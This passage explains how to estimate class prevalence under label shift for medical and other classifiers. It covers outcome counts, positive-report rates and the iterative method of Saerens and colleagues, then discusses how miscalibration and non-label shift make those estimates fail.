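Where label shift is plausible, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends that users of medical image classifiers first estimate the prevalence, then recalibrate and set the decision rule. The most reliable way to estimate prevalence is to count outcomes in the new place, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 10 of 100 patients die, the 95 percent confidence interval for the death rate runs from about 6 to 17 percent.

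Under label shift, one can also estimate the prevalence from the model's outputs, without knowing any outcomes. If a test detects a share h of events and gives false alarms for a share f of non-events, the share of positive reports is πh + (1 − π)f. Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (share of positive reports − f) / (h − f).

If the 90 percent detector gives positive reports for 18 percent of patients, the prevalence is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, or 10 percent.

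A second method, published by Saerens and colleagues in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves. The user averages the model's outputs, takes the average as the new prior, corrects the outputs with it, and repeats these steps until the average stops changing. If the honest detector comes from a population with 50 percent prevalence, the estimated prevalence among the same patients is 24, 16 and 13 percent in the first three rounds and settles at 10 percent.

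This method depends on calibration, but most existing classifiers, including deep neural networks, are uncalibrated and often overconfident, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). The overconfident version leads to an estimate of 17 percent, which is still much closer to the truth than the original 50 percent.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found the same in a simulation with distorted probabilities. Their estimates got worse as calibration worsened, but stayed far closer to the true prevalence than with no correction. They also tried the method on Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options. Jev had no training data for the tasks, so they used its average output on a separate sample as the old prior. The correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage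 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, its two worst-calibrated tasks. Recalibrating with labelled cases reduced the error much further. They created the shifts by resampling each class, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held.

An error in the estimated prevalence multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. If a hospital assumes a prevalence of 17 percent when it is actually 10 percent, it nearly doubles the odds, and a patient with a 20 percent risk appears to have a risk of about 32 percent. The hospital will then treat this patient needlessly if its treatment threshold is between 20 and 32 percent.

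If the shift isn't label shift, the corrected estimate can be less accurate than the uncorrected one. In the second hospital of the earlier example, the model classes 12.5 percent of patients as severe, but in the first hospital 37 percent of survivors were severe cases. No mixture of the first hospital's deaths and survivors has so few severe cases, so the method of Saerens and colleagues gives an estimated mortality of zero. The average of the uncorrected forecasts is 10 percent, which is the true mortality. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which assumption holds, but a few hundred recorded outcomes would show that patients are dying at about the rate the original model predicted.
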